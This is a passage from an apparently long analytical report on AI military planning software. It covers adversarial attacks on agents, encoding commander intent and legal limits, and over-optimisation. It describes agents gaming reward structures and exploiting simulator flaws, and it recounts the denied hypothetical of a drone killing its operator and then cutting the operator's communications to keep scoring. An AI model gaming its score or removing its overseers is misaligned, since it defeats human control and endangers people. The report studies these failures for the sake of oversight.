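The changes had little effect on the fourth agent, but it was poorly trained and already scored much lower. A partly trained version of one of the better agents was similarly resistant. Dabholkar and colleagues found that these weaker agents tended to choose the same action when their inputs changed slightly. That made them harder to mislead, but presumably less able to respond to real changes in the battle.

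These results are closer to a worst case than to a forecast, because the experiment assumed an attacker who knew everything about the agent's network and could alter its data before the agent used it. The opposing units followed a fixed policy, so the false information caused all of the damage.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies agents that lose some of their options. In small card games, an adversary that chose which options to remove did 2.2 to 4.8 times as much damage as random removal, with the highest figure in the largest game. The agents did not recover with further training. A planner that suddenly loses a data link or a bridge might have similar trouble, but card games are weak evidence for this.

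### Defences and their limits

The most obvious defence is to train a planner on the attacks that beat it. Tseng and colleagues tested this with the Go program KataGo. Its developers had added examples of the original attack to its training, and the improved program never lost to the original adversary. The researchers then trained that adversary further, using 8% as much computing as the defence had needed, and it won 92% of its games against the improved program.

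They also tried nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The final defender beat the earlier attackers nearly every time, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing won 81% of its games. This attacker won less often when the defender searched more deeply, so the defence had some value. Replacing the program's neural network with a different type didn't remove the weakness either.

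These results suggest that developers should test a military planner against new opponents built by people who didn't train it. Training against a varied population of opponents probably helps too, as it did in Street Fighter. Neither method can rule out remaining weaknesses.

Revising plans in response to criticism had a smaller effect in Vidra and Kanhai's benchmark. They had five agents propose friendly plans and other agents look for the strongest enemy reply to each, then revised the best two plans. The friendly side regained most of the advantage it had lost to the enemy's best-of-eight choice, but its win rate stayed at 82%. The revisions did not clearly reduce the pressure from the enemy's strongest reply.

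Dabholkar and colleagues propose handling disturbed inputs by detecting altered data and training agents on it, but they tested neither method. Staff can also compare a planner's picture of the battle with separate reports, which should catch some errors. This takes time, and it won't help if the reports come from the same compromised sensors.

Random choice protects against an enemy that predicts, but in the two-approach game the coin toss gives up 20 percentage points against an attacker who never adapts. A commander also has to accept a plan that the software picked partly by chance, and explain that choice if the attack comes from the other side.

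## How human aims and limits enter a plan

A planner can perform well against a clever simulated enemy and still recommend the wrong plan, because the score it uses to rank plans may not match what the commander wants. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a study based on Australian doctrine, describes the commander's intent as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". The intent often also includes constraints, assumptions and resources, and it lets subordinates act sensibly when no further orders arrive. A human subordinate can fill gaps in it from experience, but for most planners, someone must first turn the commander's words into numbers and rules.

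### From words to numbers

In the harbour case, the commander might tell the staff to keep supplies moving through the port for a week so the city can feed itself, spare the people who live near the launch sites, and save enough missiles for the following week. The table shows one way to translate these instructions into a plan.

| Part of the plan | Possible encoding | Who usually sets it | What the encoding loses |
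|---|---|---|---|
| Target values | Control station 10, fuel store 4 | Targeting staff, under the commander's guidance | The fuel store may matter only while the control station works |
| Success condition | At least one ship unloads each day for seven days | The commander sets the aim, and staff or developers choose the measure | A ship full of spare parts counts as much as one full of food |
| Resource limit | At most 12 missiles | Higher headquarters and supply staff | The reason for the reserve, and when it would be right to use it |
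| Forbidden actions | No attack on listed sites | Political leaders and senior commanders, within the law and with lawyers' advice | A clinic that opened yesterday is not on the list |
| Stopping condition | Stop once the control station has been silent for 48 hours | The commander, or political leaders if there is a ceasefire | The enemy may have moved the station |

Developers also make choices that the commander may never see, such as how steeply to discount later rewards. A single target value can determine the plan, as in the earlier example of the two interceptors.

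The final score in *IFPV* reflects very little of an intent. Each finished plan's score is its success rate minus weighted deductions for aircraft lost, ammunition used and straying from the planned path. Success means destroying the enemy's core target. The score has no term for harm to civilians or for the purpose of the attack. That is reasonable in a simulator that tracks only the two sides' forces, but in the harbour case the formula would give equal scores to a plan that endangered a crowded district and one that did not, if both destroyed the target with the same deductions.

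A language model can identify the purpose of an order, but it may overlook what the order omits. Whelan and Frant (2026), in *Women, Peace and Security Frameworks Must Apply to Defense AI*, tested three models on 13 conflict scenarios and scored how well their analysis considered women affected by the conflict. The average was 0.65 out of 1 when the prompts named groups such as displaced women, and 0.08 when the prompts were as brief as real field reports. Whelan and Frant advocate the policy framework behind the scoring, and the longer prompts gave the models words to repeat, so the gap may overstate the difference in reasoning. The lower score is still a concern because a planner would often have to work from brief reports.

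Sometimes no plan can satisfy every limit. *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025) includes a simple method for placing troops in the board game Risk, in which a language model extracts constraints from a player's written intent and a conventional solver enforces them. If no placement satisfies them all, the software keeps the largest set of constraints that can be satisfied together. For the harbour, this method would treat "keep four missiles in reserve" and "do not hit the hospital" as equally important, and might drop the second to save the first. A safer planner would report that no plan fits and let the commander decide which limits, if any, can change.

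### Maximising reward under a cap on harm

The usual way to add limits to a sequential decision problem is to give each kind of cost its own cap. The planner looks for the policy that maximises

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

while keeping, for every type of cost i,

E[cᵢ₀ + γcᵢ₁ + γ²cᵢ₂ + …] ≤ dᵢ

Here E is the average over possible outcomes, cᵢ is a cost such as civilian harm or missiles used, and dᵢ is the highest average amount of that cost the plan may incur. Each cost has its own limit, so using fewer missiles does not allow a plan to cause more civilian harm. The discount factor γ is harder to justify for harm than for reward, because it would count a later injury for less than one today. A limit on civilian harm should normally not use discounting.

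Suppose plan A gains 10 points and harms no civilians, while plan B gains 18 points but kills or injures two. If each civilian killed or injured subtracts p points, A scores 10 and B scores 18 − 2p. B scores higher when p is below 4, and the plans tie at 4. A cap of one civilian killed or injured excludes B no matter how many points it gains.

The penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the target values. With a penalty of 5, B scores 18 − 10 = 8 and loses to A, which scores 10. If someone doubles all the target values and leaves the penalty alone, A scores 20 and B scores 36 − 10 = 26, so B wins. The planner now selects a plan it previously rejected because of civilian harm, even though nobody decided that civilians matter less. The cap would still exclude B, because it does not depend on the target values.

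A cap has a different weakness. Harm below the limit does not lower a plan's score. If plan C gains 10.1 points with one unit of harm, a planner with only a cap will choose it over A, adding a casualty for an extra tenth of a point. Even a small penalty for harm, used alongside the cap, would prevent this.

The cap's effect also depends on whether it applies to each plan or to the policy's average. If it applies to the average, the software can toss a coin between A and B. The expected harm is then exactly one unit and the expected gain is 14, which is better than always choosing A. But half the time the commander would receive plan B, which the cap was supposed to exclude. For the limit to hold for every strike, the mathematics has to apply it to each plan.

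Learning systems often enforce average caps by adjusting the penalty during training. The penalty rises while the average is above the cap and falls while it is below. In the example, it would settle around 4, where A and B tie. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) used such penalties to train software to follow 16 commands. By the end of training, the success rate for each command was between 0.75 and 1, against a target of 0.8.

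That did not prove that the software was following commands, because a command to defend the port would count as a success even if the units were going to stay there anyway. The researchers therefore froze the software, changed one command in the middle of a game, and compared the result with a game in which the command stayed the same. After a command to build heavy or ranged units, every new military unit was of that type, compared with none in the reference game. A command to grow the economy added only one or two workers. A similar test for a strike planner would tighten a limit on civilian harm and check whether the planner's recommendations changed.

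### When the average hides a disaster

Suppose plan D gains 12 points and has a 1% chance of harming 100 people, but otherwise harms nobody. Its expected harm is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so it meets a cap of one unit and beats plan A. By this measure it is as harmful as a plan that is certain to harm exactly one person. Other measures separate the two:

| Plan | Expected harm | Chance of harming more than one person | Average harm in the worst 5% of outcomes |
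|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to harm one person | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 1% chance of harming 100 people | 1 | 1% | 20 |

The last figure for plan D is 20 because, in the worst 5% of outcomes, 100 people are harmed one fifth of the time and nobody is harmed otherwise. Finance and engineering have long used limits on the worst outcomes, and a planner can combine them with a cap on the average. Limiting only the probability of harm is not enough, because a 1% chance of harming 10,000 people would pass the same test as a 1% chance of harming 100.

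Rare disasters are also easy to miss in a simulation. If a staff simulated plan D 50 times, there would be about a 60% chance that the disaster never appeared, in which case they would probably record the plan as harmless. If commanders approved 100 such plans with independent risks, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. A limit on each strike therefore does not limit the harm from a campaign, and someone has to decide what period each limit covers.

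### Removing actions, checking rules and asking people

A planner can also remove forbidden actions before it chooses. Palmas did this to stop the defenders from aiming at drones that had already crashed, and the same technique could take protected sites off a target list. *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods* (Harradon, Golan and colleagues, 2024) uses a specialised language to restrict a learned planner to a much smaller set of meaningful actions. The restriction was meant to make learning easier, but a language that cannot express a forbidden action would also prevent the planner from proposing it.

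Removing an action works well when the action is wrong in every situation, but less well when the harm comes from a combination of actions. For example, destroying either of two bridges might be acceptable, but destroying both would cut a town off from its hospital. The software would have to check the whole plan to catch this. Removal also depends on an accurate map, because if a hospital is entered at the wrong address, the real building is left unprotected.

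Formal rule checking examines a finished plan against written conditions. Many of those conditions come from rules of engagement, which are orders from a competent military authority about when and how its forces may start or continue fighting. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues write in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* that commanders develop these rules with military lawyers before an engagement, and that the rules must comply fully with the laws of war. The rules can also be stricter than the law. For example, a senior commander might forbid a lawful attack because it could widen the war.

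*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) gives an example of such rules written for software to apply. Each rule for its simulated checkpoint has an identifier and a priority. One forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent. Another limits the system to observing and reporting if noncombatants are suspected to be present, and a third prevents an operator's instructions from overriding the rules. A checker can easily tell whether the record contains the word "confirmed", but it is much harder to establish whether a person running towards the checkpoint is attacking it or fleeing from someone else.

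Some technical papers use "rule of engagement" in a different sense. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), it is a role, such as defending a perimeter, that a language model assigns to each vehicle. A separate filter then checks the resulting commands against constraints on the vehicles and their adversaries. Because the filter is separate, it still works when the language model reasons badly. But a vehicle that keeps to its role and passes the filter may still violate the law of war.

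Two programmes at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) could improve rule checking. CODORD aims to translate obligations and permissions into logic (Oxford, 2024, *Teaching AI to understand ethical rules*). CLARA would tightly combine machine learning with automated reasoning, so that proofs could support a system's outputs (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). Such a proof can show that a plan obeys a rule if the recorded facts are true, but it cannot confirm those facts, such as whether a building marked on the map as a barracks really is one.

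Human preference feedback is useful when people can recognise a better plan but can't write down why it is better. Officers compare pairs of plans, and a model learns a score s that predicts their choices. A common version sets the probability that an officer prefers A to B at 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))). If 73% of officers choose A, A's score should be about one point higher than B's. That comparison alone doesn't show whether they chose A because it spared civilians or because they doubted that B would work. If officers have only compared plans with zero to two casualties, their choices also give the model no guidance about plan D. Because the result is still a score, a large enough gain can outweigh harm, as it can with a penalty.

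These methods suit different parts of a commander's intent. Removal and rule checking fit prohibitions that apply no matter how much a plan would gain. Penalties and preferences are better for choosing among permitted plans when less harm is always preferable but there is no exact threshold. If a prohibition is written as a penalty, the commander's software can select a plan that violates it whenever the gain is large enough.

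### What the law of war requires

The main treaty rules on choosing and attacking targets are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I. The encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* counts 175 ratifications by June 2025. The United States has signed but never ratified it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that parallel rules exist in customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty.

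**Distinction** requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if both its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time.

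**Proportionality** applies even when the target is lawful. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no exchange rate between lives and military advantage, as a penalty would, and no number of casualties that is always acceptable, as a cap would. One death can be excessive if the advantage is trivial. "Expected" refers to what an attacker can foresee with the information available, so the rule does not require a planner to multiply 1% by 100 and treat plan D as harming one person.

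**Precautions** require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimise incidental harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive. They must also give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions* explains that these duties fall on people who plan or decide on attacks as well as those who carry them out, and that greater risk to civilians calls for greater care. Software might accept plan C because its single casualty is within a cap, but if plan A is feasible and gains almost as much, choosing C is hard to reconcile with the duty to minimise harm.

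### A vehicle, a command post and a data centre

An enemy's armed uncrewed vehicle will usually be a military objective, and a planner can reasonably assume that destroying it will kill no one inside. The planner must still estimate harm to people on the same street, since the explosion or whatever the vehicle is carrying may hurt them. Autonomy does not make a vehicle military, because a delivery robot also chooses its own route. Precautions therefore include checking that the vehicle is not delivering food or evacuating the wounded.

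The people inside a staffed AI command post can differ in legal status. Soldiers working there are generally lawful targets, and their deaths do not count as civilian harm in the proportionality comparison. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight are protected from direct attack, as are civilian technicians unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities. Lawyers disagree about which technical support counts as direct participation, and repairing the air conditioning may be treated differently from adjusting targeting software during a battle. If planners label the site an "AI force" and assume that nobody is inside, they could get both the target check and the harm estimate wrong.

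A data centre that runs military planning software alongside hospital records and payment systems is even harder to assess. Its use may make it a military objective, but only if attacking it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances. If the enemy keeps a working copy of the software elsewhere, that advantage could last only minutes or not exist. The attacker must also consider foreseeable harm to employees, neighbours and patients who depend on the records. Lawyers disagree about how indirect a harm the attacker must consider, and about whether deleting data counts as damaging an object.

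Precautions could change the answer for the data centre more than for the vehicle. The attacker would need to find out which part of the site serves the military and whether another action could interrupt that service with less harm to civilians. A planner that gave the whole site one target value and counted only the people in the building would miss most of the problem. The same three rules apply to human-run forces, but AI makes some of the facts harder to establish because the military function may be software that an attacker can't see from outside.

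### ASIMOV and the attempt to score ethics

DARPA's main programme for measuring whether autonomous weapons respect such limits is ASIMOV. DARPA invited proposals in *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) and announced seven contracts that December. The programme develops benchmarks for how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it, with adherence to the commander's intent as a central concern. It does not build weapons or their algorithms. According to Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, it runs for 24 months in two phases. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said in DARPA's announcement (2024), "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

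Arkin and colleagues (two of whom work for Lockheed Martin, one of the seven contractors) propose a legal score. A score of 0 means illegal, and 1 means minimum compliance, which a human military lawyer has to define. Higher numbers show the percentage improvement over that minimum. Letters can be added for ethical abilities beyond the law, such as deliberately trying to reduce civilian casualties. In one of their examples, an armed drone finds an enemy convoy inside an area where it has permission to attack, but the convoy is close to a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. That permission does not settle whether this attack is lawful.

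Kitware received $3.9 million to break military values down into behaviour that software can observe (Kitware, 2024). *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) reports the team's first demonstration. The team derived 135 measurements from five broad principles, such as being responsible and reliable. They then tested a simulated drone that searched for assets such as a mobile radar, in 215 scenario configurations that varied concealment and the number of civilians nearby.

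The drone classified vehicles and people well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to bystanders when it should have refrained, even in easier scenarios. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. A test of mission success alone would not have revealed this failure. The test covered one simple drone in simulation, and neither it nor ASIMOV as a whole evaluates strike planners, so extending the result to them is an inference.

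The benchmark's own score can also be misleading, because failing a check can raise it. A drone that passes a check earns that check's difficulty rating, and a group of checks earns the lowest rating among those passed. In an example from Diller and colleagues, a drone passes checks rated 30, 80 and 50 in one run and scores 30, with 100% confidence. In the next run it fails the check rated 30, so its score rises to 50, the lowest remaining rating, while its confidence falls to about 66%. Its average over both runs is 40, ten points higher than if it had passed every check twice, so a commander who saw the score without the confidence figure would prefer the drone that failed.

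Researchers at the University of New South Wales, another ASIMOV contractor, examined how software could combine ethical measures when no person is available to set the weights. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, compare two invented scenarios for using an autonomous weapon. Scenario 1 averages 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and scenario 2 averages 8 and 10. The weights come from how much each measure varies across simulations:

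| Weighting method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information content | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference from the other measure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50 | 9.00 |
| Difference from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

The ranking reverses when the weight on force protection falls below about 0.46, even though neither scenario has changed. The third method uses human input in an odd way. It gives proportionality a large weight because the simulation differed from what the expert expected, and it would have given it no weight if the two had matched exactly. Akay and colleagues also write that if casualties stay high in every scenario, they vary little and should count for less. That makes sense for telling scenarios apart, but if the same weights were used to decide whether to attack at all,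 constant, severe harm would hardly matter.

The sum also has a legal problem. Akay and colleagues use force protection to approximate military advantage, but a proportionality judgement already weighs advantage against harm. Adding the force-protection and proportionality scores therefore counts advantage twice. It also lets a high enough force-protection score outweigh poor proportionality, even though the law requires every attack to be proportionate. In their design, people approve the measures before the simulation and choose a course of action afterwards. A person could therefore still reject such a plan, but the options they see would already reflect the weights.

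### Consistent rules and legal judgement

The best argument for putting legal limits into software is practical. Some of the tools in DASH-2 produced far more options than a lawyer could review in the time available. Software can check every option against the same list of protected sites, without tiring or making exceptions, and record which rule each rejected plan broke. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of language models' knowledge of military rules, suggests training small models solely to flag violations in the output of larger planners. Some legal scholars go further and argue that the rules on precautions require a certain analysis regardless of who or what performs it, so software might one day do it as well as a person.

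Human Rights Watch argues in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, partly because they cannot understand subtle signs of what people intend. This matters more for judging whether a person beside an uncrewed vehicle is a soldier or a passer-by than for recognising the vehicle itself. A planner that only proposes strikes at least leaves time for someone to check.

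The deeper objection concerns the word "excessive", and better sensors would not answer it. Two competent lawyers can agree on the number of civilians at risk and the military value of a target and still disagree about whether the attack is lawful. The drafters left the standard flexible because the circumstances of attacks vary. A fixed score replaces that judgement with its designers' view of how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies, and may change the legal test without anyone noticing. Arkin and colleagues, for instance, summarise proportionality as avoiding more force than the objective requires. The treaty compares civilian harm with military advantage, so a system built on their summary could approve an attack that used the minimum necessary force but killed far too many people.

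*ARMOR 2025* treats a high score on its benchmark as evidence of competence on structured questions, but not of readiness for autonomous use, because the benchmark does not cover deception, uncertain sensors or long plans. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which measures legal risk in language models' military decisions, calls such tests necessary but insufficient, and says they cannot settle what counts as lawful action or who is morally responsible.

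Software is therefore most reliable when applying limits that are clearly either met or broken, such as a missile cap or a ban on attacking a listed hospital. For proportionality, it can estimate who might be harmed, how uncertain that estimate is and what the strike would achieve. In the harbour case, a planner could discard every option that breaks a fixed limit, then give the commander and a lawyer those estimates for each remaining option, without combining them into a single legal score.

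## How optimisation can make a plan worse

Suppose a planner gives the harbour's commander the highest-scoring plan it found, and the port still closes on the third day. The score may have measured the wrong thing, such as launch sites destroyed rather than food reaching the city. The simulator may have misrepresented what the missiles or the drones could do. The planner may have compared thousands of plans and picked the one with the most exaggerated score. Or the plan may have used every missile on the launch sites that staff knew about, leaving none for a site they had missed.

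Searching harder for a better plan can make all of these problems worse. Over-optimisation means continuing to improve a plan's measured score after its real value has stopped improving, and it is easy to miss because the score keeps rising. Staff need to know which problem they have, because the remedies differ. For example, running a simulation more times makes the score more precise but doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing.

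### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Each tended to target the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many measures no longer tracked income as they had, and the breakdown seemed worst for those the banks had targeted.

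The economist Charles Goodhart described the British experience in a paper for a Sydney conference that year, later reprinted in a collection of his work (Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*). He remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. In a later account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited evidence. Most people now quote Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

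The US Army's body counts in Vietnam are a military example. The war's purpose was to secure South Vietnam and its people. Commanders had no front line to judge progress by, so they counted enemy dead, and officers' reputations came to depend on the count. During Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported killing about 10,900 enemy fighters but captured only 748 weapons. An Army inspector general later estimated that there may have been 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. A planner rewarded for the same count would have rated the operation a great success.

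*Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had set out a year earlier:

- In regressional Goodhart, the measure matches the goal imperfectly, so choosing the highest score also selects for error.
- In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches unusual situations where the measure no longer tracks the goal.
- In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal usually rise together, but raising the measure does not raise the goal.
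- In adversarial Goodhart, someone manipulates the measure deliberately.

If an enemy knew that the planner counted wrecked launch sites and built dummy ones in response, that would be an example of adversarial Goodhart. A plan that leaves no reserve doesn't fit any of the four types of Goodhart effect as neatly, because its score can be accurate for the situation that staff expected.

### A high score with no enemy killed

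In the AGAMOTTO experiments, software learned to score well without accomplishing its mission. One squad of about ten simulated soldiers had to destroy the other in the mock village. The software knew only its current position and the position of its objective. Corbett lists these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed (ends the episode as a success) | +5 |
| Own squad destroyed (ends the episode as a failure) | −5 |
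| Each enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| Each friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Each decision that moves closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Each decision that moves away | −0.0008 |
| Each collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |
| Reaching 5,000 steps (ends the episode) | 0 |

Corbett wanted results within six hours on hardware a small unit could own, so he used a $4,000 to $5,000 desktop computer and ran the simulation at 50 times normal speed. He tried five versions of the training. The baseline added a small "curiosity" bonus for exploring, and the other four each changed one thing about it. The rewards below are averages over the second half of training.

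| Version | Average reward | Enemies killed per episode | Friendly losses per episode | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 0 | 0 | 229 |
| No curiosity bonus | 8.20 | 0 | 0 | 155 |
| Lower learning rate | 1.77 | 0 | 1 | 209 |
| Shorter run of experience per update | 8.66 | 0 | 0 | 212 |
| No rewards for squad kills and losses | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 | 211 |

All five versions finished in time, but none learned to complete the mission. Corbett attributes this failure to training settling too early on a local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve even though a very different one would do better.

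Another possible explanation, which Corbett does not offer, is that the software could earn more by approaching the enemy than by completing the mission. In the reward table, moving closer to the enemy is the only listed event that can raise the score when nobody dies. If the software makes one decision per step, approaching for all 5,000 steps would earn 10 points, twice the bonus for completing the mission. The baseline's 7.75 points equal the reward for 3,875 such decisions. The curiosity bonus can't account for those points, because the version without it scored higher. Destroying the enemy squad also ends the episode, so the software can earn nothing more for approaching.

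However, a quick victory without losses could still score more than a long approach, because killing ten enemy soldiers would add 4.5 points to the bonus of 5. A risky fight is less attractive. Ignoring partial casualties, winning adds 9.5 points and losing subtracts 10, so a squad that could safely collect another 4 points by approaching would need about a 72% chance of winning to make the fight worthwhile.

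The software also discounted later rewards, with γ at 0.99, so it didn't simply compare 10 with 5. At that rate, the 5-point bonus is worth only about 0.0002 points from 1,000 decisions away, a tenth of the reward for a single step towards the enemy. The software would have been able to learn from the approach reward straight away, while the reward for winning was almost too small to matter until the win was close. Software can end up in a local optimum this way, so both explanations could be right.

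None of the five versions removed the approach reward, so the experiment can't test its effect. The very limited information the software received may also have kept it from learning when to fight.

The only version of AGAMOTTO that killed anyone had one of the lowest average rewards. Corbett had set some of that version's rewards to zero, so its average of 2.04 isn't comparable with the baseline's 7.75. But a developer who chose by highest average reward would have picked the version that scored 8.66 and killed nobody. The opponents were simulated soldiers, so the experiment doesn't show how AGAMOTTO would perform against an AI force, although a different opponent would not by itself correct a reward that encourages the wrong behaviour.

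### The story of the drone that killed its operator

The most famous example of a military AI gaming its score is hypothetical. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence sites. In his account, a human operator sometimes refused permission to attack, so the drone killed the operator. When the trainers took away points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

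The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton said he "misspoke", according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes a notice from the Royal Aeronautical Society, the conference's host, describing the story as a "thought experiment" from outside the military. The story had spread widely by then, and Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*, checked an Instagram video that presented it as fact.

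Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible. The story illustrates how a penalty can block one unwanted route to a reward while leaving another open, but it is not evidence that any system has behaved this way.

### Exploiting a flaw in the simulator

Even with a sensible reward, a planner can score well by exploiting a mistake in the simulated world. In early experiments at the US Army Research Laboratory, a learning agent sent armoured units across terrain they should not have been able to cross. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the simulator (*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, 2021). They add that researchers often find such behaviour only when they examine the trained policy closely.

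In *Deep reinforcement learning to assist command and control*, Park, Vindiola and colleagues (2022) report a similar result from the same laboratory. They trained an agent on hundreds of thousands of simulated battles in an Army wargame, and it found and exploited weaknesses in the wargame's design. The researchers welcomed this as an unexpected way to improve the simulator. That is reasonable in a laboratory, where a programmer can fix the flaw and start again. Military staff who found the same flaw an hour before a decision would have to discard any plan that relied on it. If they missed the flaw, they might send people to carry out the plan.

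A learning agent can exploit a flaw in a simulation just by learning that an action earns a high reward, even if that action would be impossible in the real world. A human planner would rarely think of driving tanks across impassable ground, and an officer reviewing the plan would probably spot the mistake on a map.

Errors about AI forces could be much harder to spot. If a simulator wrongly assumed that enemy drones always stop when they lose contact with each other, a planner might build its whole plan around breaking that contact. The plan would look clever on a map, and few officers would have seen the real software behave otherwise. This is an inference, since neither Army study used an AI opponent.

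### The optimiser's curse

A planner can also be misled when its reward is right and its simulator is right on average. Suppose it compares ten strike options that are all truly worth 50 points, and each estimate has a random, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will average about 65. With 1,000 options, it will average about 82, although every option is still worth 50.

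Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, quoted in the online entry *Optimizer's curse*, three alternatives are all worth zero, but the highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high. With 30 alternatives, the excess is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The curse is weaker when the options really differ, because the best option is then more likely to score highest. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their figures, but this pattern remained. If the true values also vary, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best-looking of ten options scores about 72 on average and is truly worth about 61. The best-looking of 1,000 scores about 96 and is worth about 73. Searching more options widens the gap between score and true value, but it still produces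 a better plan on average.

The curse does more damage when a planner searches one kind of option much more heavily than another, because it biases the choice towards the kind searched more. In the harbour case, suppose staff know fairly well that putting everything into defence is worth 60. If ten strike options are all worth 50, the best of them will look worth about 65, so the planner will usually recommend a strike that is 10 points worse than defending. Two of the tools in DASH-2 produced about 300 solutions per problem. With that many strike options, the best would look worth about 79, or somewhat less if many were near-copies that shared the same errors.

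Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". Before looking at the estimates, the analyst decides what values are plausible for plans of this kind, then moves each estimate towards the average, moving less reliable estimates further. If the average is 50 and true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 10, each estimate moves halfway to the average, so a plan that scores 82 is corrected to 66.

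The correction can also change how plans rank. Suppose an unfamiliar plan scores 80 with an error of 20, and a familiar one scores 72 with an error of 5. With the same average of 50 and spread of 10, the unfamiliar plan falls to 56 and the familiar one only to about 68. This could matter a lot against AI forces, where estimates for unfamiliar plans are probably the least reliable. But staff need to know roughly how large the errors are to make the correction, and they would have little basis for estimating this against an enemy nobody has fought.

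A blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes a paper, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, that independently reached a similar correction. That paper has had three citations in 20 years.

Running each plan through the simulator many times is an easier way to reduce random error. The Army's OpSim simulator can play a five-hour brigade battle 270 times in just under three seconds, according to *Peering Through the Fog of War* (Park, Logie and colleagues, 2022). If luck changes a plan's score by about 10 points from one run to the next, averaging 270 runs reduces that error to about 0.6. The remaining error comes from the simulator itself, and averaging doesn't reduce it. If the simulator scores a certain kind of plan 20 points too high in every run, the average will also be 20 points too high.

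### When more search lowers the true value

With normally distributed errors, a longer search usually still finds a better plan. Rare but very large errors can reverse this. Suppose 99 plans in 100 get accurate scores, and their true values average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. The remaining plan in 100 exploits a flaw in the simulator. It scores 200 but is truly worth only 20. The planner always picks the highest score:

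| Plans compared | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 50 |
| 10 | 78 | 61 |
| 100 | 154 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 20 |

A short search improves the plan because it probably doesn't include any plan that exploits the flaw in the scoring. A search of 1,000 plans almost certainly includes one and selects it. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the longest search had produced the best plan.

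*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the general case, in which a measure M equals the goal G plus an error. With normal errors, the effect is weak. If extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme true values, M and G become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options, so the ones that look best tend to be worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. This makes it suitable for simulator flaws, because a plan that depends on an impossible move is likely to be both overrated and bad in reality.

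Learned rewards can fail in a similar way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), researchers optimised language models against a learned score and checked the results with a separate "gold" score. The gold score rose at first, then fell with further optimisation. The researchers warned that their formulas for this pattern might break down once models were capable enough to manipulate the learned score deliberately. The models are now old and the experiment did not involve strike planning, but its measured scores show the same kind of rise and fall as the invented numbers in the table.

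### Plans with nothing to spare

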